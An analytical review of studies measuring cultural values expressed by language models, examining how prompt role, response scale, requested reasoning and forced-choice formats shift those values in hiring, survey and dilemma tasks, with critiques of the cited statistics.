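# Prompt-sensitive cultural values in language models: consequences for users in different cultures, fairness and mitigation

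## Cultural values in language models and how they are measured

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on these models. People now ask these assistants about marriages, ageing parents, difficult bosses and money, and many such questions have no answer that every society would accept. The reply therefore usually leans one way, for example towards obedience or independence, or towards the family or the individual. An *expressed value* is a leaning of this kind inferred from a model's answers. The term does not imply that the model holds the value.

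A hypothetical case shows how a model's cultural leaning can change with the prompt. A woman has a job offer abroad, but her widowed father has begun to need help at home and expects her to stay. She describes this to a counselling app whose developers have told the model to act as a warm personal adviser, to think before replying and to answer in prose. The model writes three paragraphs about how her own life matters too, and suggests paid care and regular visits. She then pastes the same account into a form on her local care agency's website. The agency's software uses the same model, but its developers have told it to act as a case assessor and to rate from 1 to 5, without giving reasons, how strong a duty she has to provide the care herself. With these instructions, the model rates her duty as strong, at 4.

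The family's situation and the model are the same both times, but the settings differ. Developers fix most of these settings in the *system prompt*, a block of instructions that comes before the user's message and that the user normally never sees. The system prompt gives the model an *assigned role*, here adviser or assessor. The app also uses a *reasoning mode*, a setting or instruction that makes the model write out reasoning before it answers, while the agency's software requires an answer that is only a number. That number comes from a *response scale*, the set of ratings the model can choose from. Engineers also use "scale" to mean the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) inside a model. *Model size* is a clearer term for that, since a study may well vary both.

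### Yardsticks borrowed from surveys of people

Calling the app's reply individualist, or the agency's rating traditional, requires a way to measure cultural values, and researchers have mostly taken theirs from surveys of people. A common choice is the World Values Survey (WVS), an international programme that has run in waves since 1981. According to the University of Michigan's *World Values Survey* page, it has covered over 120 countries with almost 90% of the world's population. One of its questions is directly relevant to the daughter's problem. *Family policy from a global perspective* reports that interviewers ask whether people agree, on a five-point scale, that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. Respondents also rate how important God is in their lives, from 1 to 10. In Egypt, 96.8% chose 10 in 2018 (World Values Survey, 2023). In the United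 States, 15.7% chose 1, "not at all important", in 2017 (World Values Survey, 2024).

The Inglehart-Welzel map reduces such answers to two scores per country. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten items it uses: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, petition signing, the importance of God, the acceptability of homosexuality and of abortion, national pride, and two composite indices, one for post-materialism and one for autonomy. Factor analysis, which finds the few directions along which answers vary together, turns the ten items into two scores for each respondent, and the average scores of a country's respondents determine its place on the map. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and the horizontal axis from survival to self-expression values. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains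 the vertical axis by the weight of religious doctrine in a society and the horizontal axis by how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives, which is close to what the woman with the job offer is asking about.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) treats distance on the map as a measure of how similar societies are, without ranking them. The association that makes the map, however, describes the movement of richer and better-educated populations towards the upper right as "an emancipatory moral progression". This matters when the map is used to judge whether a model is biased, because the association thinks humanity is heading towards that corner.

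Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, compared national cultures on six dimensions: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, uncertainty avoidance, masculinity (achievement and assertiveness as against care and cooperation), long-term orientation and indulgence. Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) asks people to picture an ideal job and to rate how important certain features of it would be, from 1 ("of utmost importance") to 5 ("of very little or no importance"). One feature is security of employment. The scoring is plain arithmetic, which Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, set out for individualism as follows:

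individualism = 35 × (m04 − m01) + 35 × (m09 − m06) + constant

Each m is the average answer to a numbered question. Question 4 is about job security, question 1 about time for personal life, question 9 about having a job that family and friends respect, and question 6 about interesting work. A higher answer means lower importance, so the score rises when people care less about security than about their own time.

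The multipliers make the index sensitive to small changes in the answers. If a model rates job security "very important" in every run instead of "of utmost importance", its individualism score rises by 35 points. That is about twice the gap between the United States (60) and China (43) in the Hofstede country scores that *CDEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared with models.

Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module* page restricts the survey to comparisons between matched samples from two or more societies and rules out studies of a single group. According to the page, people can compute their own scores, but these do not reveal their culture. Fifty runs of one model are not a matched sample, so Hofstede's own organisation would object to using the survey on language models in this way.

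*Basic Human Values*, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, starts with individuals rather than nations. It identifies ten kinds of value that people in all cultures recognise, among them tradition, security, benevolence, self-direction and power. They form a circle in which neighbouring values are easy to pursue together and values on opposite sides conflict. A questionnaire documented by the German social-science institute GESIS gives 21 short portraits of people and asks respondents to rate how much each one is like them on a six-point scale. The portrait for tradition describes someone who tries to follow the customs of their religion or family, and one for self-direction describes someone who likes to be free and make their own decisions. Some respondents say "like me" to nearly everything, so GESIS recommends subtracting each person's average rating from their score on each value. The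 result shows how much a value such as tradition matters to that person compared with the others. The same correction would help with language models, which may also favour one end of a response scale.

### Asking a model and watching it choose

Researchers can put the questions from all these instruments directly to a model and record the number it gives. They can also ask a model to forecast its own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) described a conflict between two values and asked in what share of 100 such situations the model would put the first above the second. In the indirect method, the researcher gives the model a dilemma, lets it choose or advise, and infers the value from the option it picks. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) names the two using terms from economics, where stated preferences are what people say they prefer and revealed preferences are what their choices show.

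The two methods often give different results. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared them directly. It turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 questions, each with four possible actions that stood for different Schwartz values, and also gave the models a longer version of the portrait questionnaire. The values the models declared corresponded only weakly to the values in their choices, and the same was true of the human participants, so the gap is not unique to language models. A questionnaire score is still poor evidence of what advice the daughter will get.

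Inferring values from choices also has problems. Researchers must first decide which option represents which value, and the format can force a leaning that would not appear in free conversation. Wang and colleagues wrote nearly 3,000 two-option questions for the Hofstede dimensions. One asks whether to handle a disagreement with a team leader by conforming, because leaders have more experience, or by arguing, because every member's view counts. OpenAI's GPT-4 chose the low-power-distance option about three times in four. But when Wang and colleagues removed the options and asked 60 of their questions in open form, GPT-4 gave a balanced, two-sided answer in about five cases out of six. The forced-choice leaning will therefore affect a hiring tool that must output yes or no, while people chatting with the model will mostly see balanced answers.

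### What models express when nobody names a culture

The *cultural default* is the set of values a model expresses when the prompt specifies no culture or country. Most studies place it among rich Western countries, and many place it near the United States. Tao and colleagues set the pattern in 2024. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), they gave five GPT models the ten map questions and found the models close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Luther and Brown used Hofstede's survey to compare eight models with six countries, none of them Nordic, and found five of the models closest to the United States.

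Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the map exercise with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Ten gave enough answers to be placed on the map, and all ten, including the Chinese models, fell in the self-expression half. The other two refused some questions. Llama 3.1-8B gave no rating for homosexuality or abortion under any wording, and AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic speakers, gave no answer on national pride.

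Rahman and Salam (2026) found in *CCD-Bench* that models leaned towards values from outside America. They took 2,182 everyday dilemmas from Wang and colleagues' collection and had an OpenAI reasoning model write ten one-sentence answers to each. Each answer reflected the values of a different world region in GLOBE, a study of culture and leadership in 62 societies that has ten such regions. Human reviewers checked that each answer would seem reasonable in its region and did not name the region. Rahman and Salam then asked 17 models to pick one answer to each dilemma, rotating the order so that each region's answer appeared equally often in each position.

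All 17 models picked the Nordic answer most often. They chose it 20.2% of the time on average, compared with the 10% expected from random choice, and the share ranged from 16.1% for Cohere's command-r to 30.6% for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On family dilemmas the Nordic share reached 23.9%. The English-speaking ("Anglo") region got only 11.3%, slightly less than Sub-Saharan Africa at 11.5%. Eastern Europe (5.6%) and the Middle East and North Africa (5.8%) had the lowest shares. Rahman and Salam call this worldview Western-centric, which seems to me too broad a label. About four in five picks went to other regions, and Rahman and Salam themselves interpret the less favored answers as those that stress hierarchy and strong loyalty to the in-group.

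The results of a smaller study from April 2026 are also mixed. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash complete sentences such as "Time is like …", some naming a country and some not. They collected 600 metaphors for time, death, success, family and freedom, turned each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured whether the no-country metaphors were closer to the American ones or to those for Japan, China, India and Brazil. In six of the twenty comparisons, the no-country metaphors were closer to the American ones, and in two they were closer to another country's (Japan's for success, Brazil's for freedom). The other twelve, including all four for family, showed no reliable difference. Chang and colleagues conclude that the default does not consistently favour a single worldview, although their abstract stresses "Western defaultism".

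Both statements are defensible, but the four strongest results all point to the United States. The two exceptions barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, which one or two results in twenty would reach by chance. It is also unclear what the distances measure. For death in India, 17 of the 20 metaphors used the same image of a clay pot breaking and the air inside rejoining the sky, and any plain English sentence would be far from that image.

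### Why the instruments disagree

The studies disagree partly because each can report only the closest match among the places it includes. Luther and Brown's list could not have produced a Nordic result. Tao and colleagues' map places the Nordic countries within Protestant Europe, so their finding is more compatible with the Nordic one than the labels "American" and "Nordic" suggest. The source of the answer options also matters. The Nordic answers in *CCD-Bench* are an OpenAI model's interpretation, in English, of what Nordic values imply. Models may choose these answers only because training that rewarded agreeable replies led them to favour consensual, even-handed advice. Testing this would require people from the ten regions to choose among the same answers.

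The wording of the prompt can also change the result. Nguyen and Ahmad asked the same ten questions in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. Mistral-7B's position on the map shifted by 2.4 units, a distance comparable to that between countries, while one of the Qwen models hardly moved. They also compared the noise in each model's answers to a question, from random sampling and rewording, with the spread between models on that question. The noise was larger in 49 of 117 cases (42%). Khan and colleagues had already reported in 2025 that cultural measurements of models were unstable.

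This weakens some claims more than others. The ratio compares models with one another, so when it is high, a researcher cannot tell which of two models is more secular. It is of little use for judging whether both models' values are far from Egypt's. In both surveys and forced choices, models answering in English lean towards personal autonomy and away from hierarchy, though the open answers and the metaphors support this less clearly. Attempts to match any one model precisely to a country have not held up. Nearly all the evidence is in English and comes from models older than the best of late 2026.

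For the woman with the job offer, the model's cultural position matters less than how its answers change. Some changes are *cultural adaptation*, where the model responds to a relevant fact about her situation or culture, such as the eldest child in her family always staying. Others are *incidental variation*, caused by something that should not matter, such as the order of the options. She cannot tell which kind of change has affected her answer because she sees only one product at a time. Her father never sees the prompt, and the agency's number may determine what help he gets. If the values a model expresses change with its settings, who is affected, and is that unfair to them?

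## How response scale, role and requested reasons change a hiring judgement

Whether a shifting judgement is unfair depends partly on how far the settings alone can shift it, and the most detailed measurements of that come from hiring. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had five models from 2024 or early 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large) rate job applications, and varied how they asked for the ratings. They were testing an assumption behind most attempts to place models on a cultural map, that a model's cultural leaning stays the same when only the form of the question changes.

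### Six hundred pairs of cover letters

Khan and colleagues started with a public collection of 813 cover letters for technology jobs. GPT-4o rewrote letters towards the two poles of each Hofstede dimension, such as an individualist and a collectivist tone, and was told to keep the content and length the same. The researchers drew 100 of these pairs for each of the six dimensions. The five models then rated the letters, so any cultural leaning would appear in how they rated applicants.

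GPT-4o determined how a "short-term oriented" letter sounds, and such a letter may simply be a weaker application. A model that doesn't choose it isn't necessarily expressing a cultural value. This limits what we can conclude from the model's preferences, but it matters less when testing whether those preferences change with the prompt while the letters stay the same.

One of the four changes to the prompt was the rating format. In the comparative format, the model received both letters and gave one rating, from 1 for a strong preference for letter A to 5 for a strong preference for letter B. In the separate format, it rated each letter alone, and the difference between the two ratings counted as its preference. The comparative format produced more extreme preferences. The separate format mostly produced preferences near neutral, partly because two competent letters that each get a 4 differ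 by zero, even if a model that received both would pick one.

The response scale had four, five or six points. One sentence in the prompt assigned the role of hiring manager, career coach or job applicant. Some prompts called for two or three sentences of reasons before the rating, and others called for the rating alone.

For every dimension and every change, Khan and colleagues calculated an effect size and ran a permutation test. The test shuffles the ratings between the conditions 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled data give an effect at least as large as the observed one. In the table, "n.s." (not significant) marks effects that were matched or exceeded in more than 5% of the shuffles.

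| Dimension | Comparative or separate | Response scale | Role | Reasons requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.043 (n.s.) | 0.069 | 0.293 | 0.178 (n.s.) |
| Indulgence | 0.168 | 0.088 | 0.064 (n.s.) | 0.487 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.053 (n.s.) | 0.067 | 0.367 | 0.770 |
| Masculinity | 0.076 | 0.031 (n.s.) | 0.088 (n.s.) | 0.283 |
| Power distance | 0.025 (n.s.) | 0.046 | 0.106 (n.s.) | 0.015 (n.s.) |
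| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102 | 0.043 | 0.338 | 0.298 (n.s.) |

Fourteen of the 24 effects are significant, and no dimension changed significantly under all four prompt changes. Asking for reasons produced the largest effects. On long-term orientation, ratings clustered around 4 when the model gave only a number but spread from 1 to 5 when it also had to give reasons. On indulgence, the most common rating went from 1 to 4, which in the comparative format is a switch from a strong preference for one letter to a mild preference for the other.

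Power distance had the most stable average of the dimensions. Neither the role nor the request for reasons changed it reliably, and the response scale changed it only slightly. But the test compares only averages, so it can miss changes in individual ratings. When reasons were requested, the power-distance ratings went from widely dispersed to tightly clustered around almost the same average. Some applicants must therefore have received quite different ratings with and without the request.

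### What the effect sizes measure

The values in the long-term orientation row for requested reasons (0.770), role (0.367) and response scale (0.067) come from two formulas and are in at least three different units, so they cannot be used to compare how much each one matters.

When a change had two versions, such as reasons or no reasons, Khan and colleagues used a weighted mean difference:

effect = |w₁μ₁ − w₂μ₂|

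Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average ratings in the two conditions, and w₁ and w₂ are the shares of all ratings that fall in each. When a change had three versions, as with the roles and the response scales, they used a weighted standard deviation of the averages:

effect = √[w₁(μ₁ − μ̄)² + w₂(μ₂ − μ̄)² + w₃(μ₃ − μ̄)²]

where μ̄ is the weighted average of all the ratings. This formula gives zero whenever the three averages are equal, as it should. The formula for two versions does so only if the two groups are the same size.

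Suppose ratings average 4 without reasons and 3 with them. With equal groups, the effect is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, half the real gap. The effect rises to 0.78 if 54% of the ratings come from the condition without reasons, and falls to 0.22 if 46% do. If reasons change nothing and both averages are 3.5, a 54 to 46 split still gives an effect of 0.28.

Unequal group sizes would explain why, in the last column of the table, the effect for uncertainty avoidance (0.298) is not significant while the smaller effect for masculinity (0.283) is significant at the 0.001 level. The permutation test keeps the group sizes fixed, so the shuffled data contain the same spurious component, and an effect that looks large may be no larger than chance would produce. The test can also miss real changes. In the example where 46% of ratings come without reasons, the one-point drop gives an effect of 0.22, but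 shuffled data would typically give about 0.28, so the test would not detect the drop. The null results for reasons are therefore weaker evidence of stability than they appear.

The units also differ. For comparative and separate rating, preferences ran from −1 to 1. To compare response scales of different lengths, Khan and colleagues converted each rating to a position between 0 and 1. The role effects are evidently in ordinary rating points from 1 to 5, since an effect of 0.367 on long-term orientation fits the highest and lowest role averages, 3.74 and 2.92, only in those units. The effects of requested reasons must be in rating points too, because on a range from 0 to 1, a value of 0.770 would require more than three quarters of all ratings to come from one condition.

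Dividing rating points by four makes them roughly comparable with the response-scale results. The role effect on long-term orientation becomes 0.09, and the effect of requested reasons becomes about 0.19 if the groups were equal. The response-scale effect stays at 0.067. The role effect is therefore about 1.4 times the response-scale effect, compared with about five times in the table, before the division.

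Even the 0.067 may not reflect any change of judgement, because the scales differ in their verbal labels as well as their number of points. "Very likely" is the top rating on the four-point and five-point scales but the second-highest on the six-point scale, below "extremely likely". A model that rated every letter "very likely" would score 1, 1 and 0.8 after conversion, and the formula would give an effect of 0.094, which is larger than any value in the response-scale column. An employer who uses the converted scores in a ranking would still get different results from the different scales, but the conversion alone could be the cause.

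### Should a manager, a coach and an applicant agree?

Khan and colleagues describe the three roles as trivial variations and count any difference between them as instability. That assumption should be tested separately, since people in these roles want different things. A hiring manager who prefers a letter is choosing whom to hire, while an applicant is presumably choosing which letter to send and may dislike one that would work well.

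The prompts differ in more than the job title. The applicant is looking for a position that fits their skills and aspirations, while the manager works for "an organization focused on improvement and progress". That phrase alone could lead the model to favour a letter about long-range plans, and long-term orientation is the dimension on which the roles differed most.

The career coach helps to separate these explanations. The coach helps organisations evaluate candidates, which is nearly the manager's job, but the coach's prompt lacks the phrase about progress. On long-term orientation, the manager and the coach both gave clearly higher ratings than the applicant. If the three groups were the same size, the published figures imply an average of about 3.65 for the middle role, close to the highest average of 3.74 and far from the applicant's 2.92. The phrase about progress therefore explains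 little. Most of the difference is between the two roles that assess applications and the one that writes them, and it may be perfectly reasonable.

The individualism result is harder to defend because the coach's ratings were close to the applicant's, and both were higher than the manager's, even though the coach and manager were assessing the same letters for employers. On uncertainty avoidance, the same arithmetic implies a gap of about 0.4 rating points between coach and manager. These gaps are more likely to be incidental than the headline figure of 0.367. Ratings of the same letters by real managers, coaches and applicants would show how much the roles should differ. A prompt that changed only the job title would show how much of the effect came from the additional wording.

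A similar problem affects the request for reasons. The instruction told the model to reason before rating, but the answer template put the rating before the reasoning. A model that followed the template wrote its rating first, so the reasons it then wrote could not have influenced the rating. The 0.770 shows that asking for reasons can change a rating, but it is poor evidence that the reasoning itself caused the change.

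### Order, format and country instructions in surveys

The models' answers to direct questions about values were no steadier than their hiring judgements. Khan and colleagues used 180 four-option questions that people in 15 countries had answered. The questions came from GlobalOpinionQA, which combines the World Values Survey with Pew Research Center polls. They reversed the order of the options, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important", and had the models reply with either an option's number or its full text. All five models changed a significant share of their answers, and the average shift was often larger than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

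One step on a four-option question is 0.33, so a model reaches 0.114 if it moves by one step on about a third of the questions. The benchmark is also fairly easy to exceed, because a country's score averages many people and averages lie much closer together than individuals do, so the comparison does not show that reversing the list moves a model as far as the distance between a typical American and a typical Nigerian. It still shows that the layout of a question can determine which country a model appears to resemble, which is a serious problem for studies that report such resemblances.

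Khan and colleagues also tried to steer the models with cultural prompting, which means telling a model which country to answer for. One prompt told the model to imagine being a person from the country and to convince readers that a typical person from there had chosen the answers. An optimisation program called DSPy built the other prompt, which included worked examples, using half of the questions and the human answers to them. With both prompts, the models' answers were, on average, further from those of the country they were told to imitate than another country's human answers were. The average distance between a model's answers and human answers was 6.14 times the distance between two countries with the first prompt, and 1.94 times with the optimised one. The lowest ratios for any model were 5.66 and 1.38.

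The figure of 6.14 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the data, though. If two countries typically differ by 0.114 or more on a question, 6.14 would mean the models' answers were about 0.7 away from those of the people they were imitating, on a scale from 0 to 1. Randomly chosen answers would be only about 0.4 away. Something besides poor imitation, such as a mismatch in how the answers were coded, probably contributed to the figure. The 1.94 is more plausible and is still evidence against the optimised prompt.

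Khan and colleagues also tested whether a few cultural dimensions predict the others. They had the models fill in Hofstede's survey for dozens of countries, then grouped the countries by their scores on one dimension, then two, and so on up to five. Groupings based on few dimensions matched the grouping based on all of them hardly better than chance. With most of the dimensions included, agreement rose above 0.8 on an index where 1 means identical groupings. Some of that rise is automatic, since a grouping based on nearly all the data must resemble one based on all of it. The human data showed the same pattern, so it reflects the nature of cultural dimensions more than a defect of models. An employer who finds that a model treats individualist and collectivist letters alike therefore still knows little about how it treats deferential or cautious ones.

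### When the model can answer in its own words

All these tests make the model choose from a list, but Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) also used open questions in *Break the Checkbox*. Their five models, among them GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, answered as a married, well-educated man of 52 from Berlin, Dhaka or New York. Each model got the ten Inglehart-Welzel questions and Hofstede's 24 questions in four forms: with the original options, with the options reversed, as an open question requiring a clear stance, and as an open question the model could answer freely. GPT-4o then converted the open answers into survey ratings. The researchers checked 200 of these conversions and agreed with about 96% of them.

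The main score gives partial credit for near misses. For a rating question it is

score = 1 − |model's answer − survey answer| / (number of options − 1)

averaged over the ten map questions. Reversing the options moved it a long way. GPT-4's match with the United States fell from 73.9% to 49.4%, while Mistral Large 2's match with Bangladesh rose from 56.7% to 75.6%. In one example, GPT-4o as the man from Berlin rated the importance of God at 6 out of 10. With the numbers reversed it answered 8, which is a 3 on the original scale.

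Kabir and colleagues also conclude that models match a culture better when they can answer freely, but the evidence for this is weaker. In English, an open form gave the best match in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and country. Two of the four forms were open, so seven or eight would be expected if the form made no difference. The published scores for Bengali prompts can't be used to test the conclusion because, for all five models, three of the four repeat an English score from the neighbouring column, apparently through a copying error. On Hofstede's dimensions, only 3 of 60 English-language correlations between models and countries were statistically significant. All three came from open questions, but chance would produce about that many. In German, Bengali and Filipino, the open answers often correlated negatively with the survey.

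The open forms also change the question. Respondents to Hofstede's original item rate how important pleasant colleagues are to them, whereas in the open version the model is prompted for an opinion on the statement that such colleagues are of utmost importance "for the Germans". A model can respond from general knowledge about Germany, without adopting a German point of view.

About 5% to 7% of the open answers for Germany and the United States took no position that GPT-4o could convert into a rating, mostly on God and abortion, while every answer for Bangladesh and the Philippines took one. Kabir and colleagues interpret these evasions as faithful to secular societies that prize individual autonomy. The evasions may equally reflect the models' usual caution on contested subjects, which a Bangladeshi persona overrides but a German one does not. Neither they nor GPT-4's balanced replies to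 Wang and colleagues' open questions would be visible if the only permitted answer were a number.

### The dispute over forced choices

What a model would do if it could decline to choose is also at issue between Khan and colleagues and Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering*. The latter presented models with pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving $5,000 or a ceramic mug, and required them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question 20 times, ten times in each order. Then they gave every outcome x a utility, with an average μ(x) and a spread σ(x), chosen so that the following formula fitted the observed choices as closely as possible:

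P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Φ turns the gap between two average utilities into the probability of choosing x, which is 50% when the averages are equal and close to 100% when x is far ahead. If the fitted utilities also predict choices not used in the fitting, the choices follow a consistent order. The utilities predicted 92.0% of such choices for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that flipped a coin every time.

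Mazeika and colleagues concluded that large models have coherent value systems, and reported that GPT-4o values lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Khan and colleagues suspected that the lack of a neutral option had created this ranking. They asked GPT-4o whether to save a person from one country or a person from another, for every pairing of 11 countries and in both orders. The model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose "no preference" in every comparison.

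Mazeika and colleagues' method partly addresses this problem. It presents each pair of outcomes in both orders, so an indifferent model that always says "A" will choose each outcome half the time, and the formula will give the two outcomes equal utility. Their results are therefore not noise. But the method cannot distinguish a preference the model would express without being forced to choose from a tie-breaker that operates only when ties are forbidden. The coin-flip comparison does not help, because most of the 500 outcomes are much easier to rank than two human lives.

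The neutral answer also doesn't prove that GPT-4o treats nationalities equally. "No preference" is the obviously acceptable reply to a question about whose life to save, and *Knowing But Not Doing* found that models' stated preferences are a weak guide to their choices. The two results are compatible if GPT-4o avoids ranking lives when a neutral answer is allowed but follows a fairly consistent order when it has to choose. Which result matters depends on the product. A chatbot that gives advice can say that two candidates are equally good, but software that must fill one interview slot has to pick between them using whatever tie-breaker it has.

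### Later models

Like GPT-4o, many models often choose a neutral option when one is available. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed them to answer "equal preference" or "depends". Depending on the model, between 48.2% and 100% of the answers were neutral. AI companies set out these values for their models, so they aren't cultural values, but the format problem is the same.

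Mahajan and colleagues' other main result gives some support to forced choices. They ranked the values using only the comparisons in which a model volunteered a preference, then checked this ranking against the model's forced choices in 3,000 dilemmas. It matched those choices much better than a ranking from forced comparisons did. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. So when a model's preferences were strong enough for it to state them despite being able to abstain, they did show up in its forced choices. When the models could also abstain in the dilemmas, many did so often enough that the correlation fell to around zero or below. Putting a model's own ranking into its system prompt did not reliably make its choices match the ranking, and it made the Claude models less consistent with their stated values.

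Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest recent evidence on how the task affects a model's choices, in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They embedded the same two-way choices in five tasks: a plain question, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. The models wrote out their reasoning within the task and then chose. The researchers used one set of choices to rank 15 countries on criteria from "better vibes" to how democratic they are. Across five models, switching tasks changed the choices significantly in 37% of 300 tests. For Llama 3.3 70B alone, the figure was also 37%, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing the randomness setting.

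Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, was the most sensitive to the task, with significant changes in 33 of 60 tests, while Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, was the least sensitive, with 15. Trhlik and colleagues also repeated the utility measurements with 50 outcomes. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times as high in the most favourable task as in the least favourable, and 3.68 times as high for Claude. Rates of this kind underlie the claim about American, Chinese and Pakistani lives.

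As with the hiring roles, it is debatable how much of this variation is arbitrary. A school essay and a video script have different audiences, so a writer might reasonably make different points in each. But a different audience does not justify a different choice of which country has the higher life expectancy, and some of those choices also changed with the task.

The overall order of the 50 outcomes, however, barely changed between tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. Saving lives stayed above receiving money, and money above debt. The changes were among outcomes of the same kind, such as averting a death in one region or another. Two cover letters with the same content but different tones are similarly close, so the role, the rating format and the request for reasons are more likely to change the choice between two similar applicants than between a strong one and a weak one.

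## How values differ when the model advises, acts or judges

In the hiring study, the manager, the coach and the applicant all rated the same cover letters, but developers also assign roles that differ more. One product tells a user what to do about a problem with a landlord, while another writes to the landlord for the user. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tests four such roles, in which the model advises someone, acts as an agent, chooses on a person's behalf, or judges what someone else has done.

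Each scenario in the test describes a short situation and offers two defensible options. The scenarios cover seven themes (arts, education, family, lifestyle, science, wellness and work) and eight narrow values, which Didenko and colleagues call facets. The facets belong to two axes adapted from the Inglehart-Welzel map. Agnosticism, relativism, scepticism and defiance are on the axis from sacred to secular values. Autonomy, choice, equality and voice are on the axis from obedient to emancipative values, where "emancipative" means favouring personal freedom and an equal say. The test has 224 scenarios, one for each combination of the seven themes, four roles and eight facets. On autonomy in the family, for instance, the model might advise a student whose parents oppose her choice of degree, or judge a man who moved out against his father's wishes.

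Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios, and three experts screened them. Twenty models then answered each scenario 30 or 50 times, with the randomness setting at zero. A model's score is the share of its answers that are secular or emancipative.

### Twenty models in four roles

Averaged over all models and both axes, the score was 0.669 when models advised, 0.573 when they acted as agents, 0.619 when they chose for someone and 0.797 when they judged. Didenko and colleagues describe the gap between judging and acting as a difference in emancipative values, but these averages also include the secular choices.

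| Model | Adviser | Agent | Choosing for someone | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.843 | 0.785 | 0.846 | 0.880 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.736 | 0.788 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| GPT-5 | 0.585 | 0.484 | 0.542 | 0.718 |
| Sonar Pro | 0.626 | 0.353 | 0.550 | 0.676 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.671 | 0.422 | 0.539 | 0.719 |
| T-Lite | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.561 | 0.857 |

The table shows how often each model picked the second option, which was nearly always the secular or emancipative one. All twenty models picked it most often when judging. Sixteen picked it less often as agents than as advisers. Perplexity's Sonar Pro had the largest drop, from about five in eight answers as an adviser to about one in three as an agent. The other four models, including Mistral Medium 3.1 and the Russian model T-Lite, picked it more often as agents.

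Didenko and colleagues measure a model's role sensitivity as the difference between its highest and lowest scores across roles on one axis. On the emancipative axis, this ranged from 0.071 for DeepSeek v3.2 to 0.461 for the Russian model GigaChat 2 Max. On the secular axis, it ranged from 0.094 for Mistral Medium 3.1 to 0.500 for A-vibe, another Russian model. A model can be steady on one axis but not the other, as with DeepSeek, whose sensitivity on the secular axis was 0.356.

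A few scenarios could change the 6.5-fold figure considerably, because each role has only 28 per axis. DeepSeek's range of 0.071 is a difference of two scenarios, and GigaChat's 0.461 is a difference of about thirteen. If a model ignored its role and chose the emancipative option 65% of the time, chance differences in which scenarios fell into each role would still produce a range of about 0.19 on average. The steadiest models' ranges are below that, so their exact values mean little. But the typical model's range was 0.349 on the emancipative axis and 0.289 on the secular one, which is more than chance would usually produce.

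### Rank order can survive when scores change

Didenko and colleagues' main claim is about order. They ranked the twenty models within each role and measured how well the four rankings agreed, using a statistic called Kendall's W. It is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when they show no overall agreement. To calculate it, one adds up each model's ranks across the roles. If the roles agree, some models collect very low totals and others very high ones; if they disagree, the totals bunch together. Without ties, the formula is

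W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)), where S = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²

Here m is the number of rankings, n is the number of models, Rᵢ is the rank total of model i and R̄ is the average total. Didenko and colleagues used a version that corrects for ties.

Suppose three models choose the emancipative option in 80%, 65% and 50% of scenarios as advisers, and in 60%, 45% and 30% as agents. They rank first, second and third in both roles, so their rank totals are 2, 4 and 6, and S is 8. W is then 12 × 8 / (4 × 24) = 1, which indicates perfect stability even though every model chooses the emancipative option 20 percentage points less often as an agent.

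Across the four roles, W was 0.740 on the emancipative axis and 0.510 on the secular axis. Four unrelated rankings would give 0.25 on average and would rarely exceed 0.373, so both values show more agreement than expected by chance. W is easier to interpret when converted to the average correlation between pairs of rankings, (mW − 1)/(m − 1) for m rankings. A W of 0.510 corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.347.

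The next table compares the effect of changing the role with the effects of the other changes Didenko and colleagues tested. The second number in each cell is the correlation expected if the change had no effect on the rankings. It is below 1 for role and theme because each role and theme uses different scenarios, which alters the rankings even when models are perfectly consistent. Didenko and colleagues estimated it by repeatedly shuffling scenarios between roles or themes. They also tested eleven of the models in Russian and at a second randomness setting.

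| What changed | Emancipative axis | Secular axis |
|---|---|---|
| Role | 0.653 of 0.798 | 0.347 of 0.559 |
| Theme | 0.592 of 0.685 | 0.413 of 0.436 |
| Language | 0.901 of 1 | 0.791 of 1 |
| Randomness setting | 0.966 of 1 | 0.989 of 1 |

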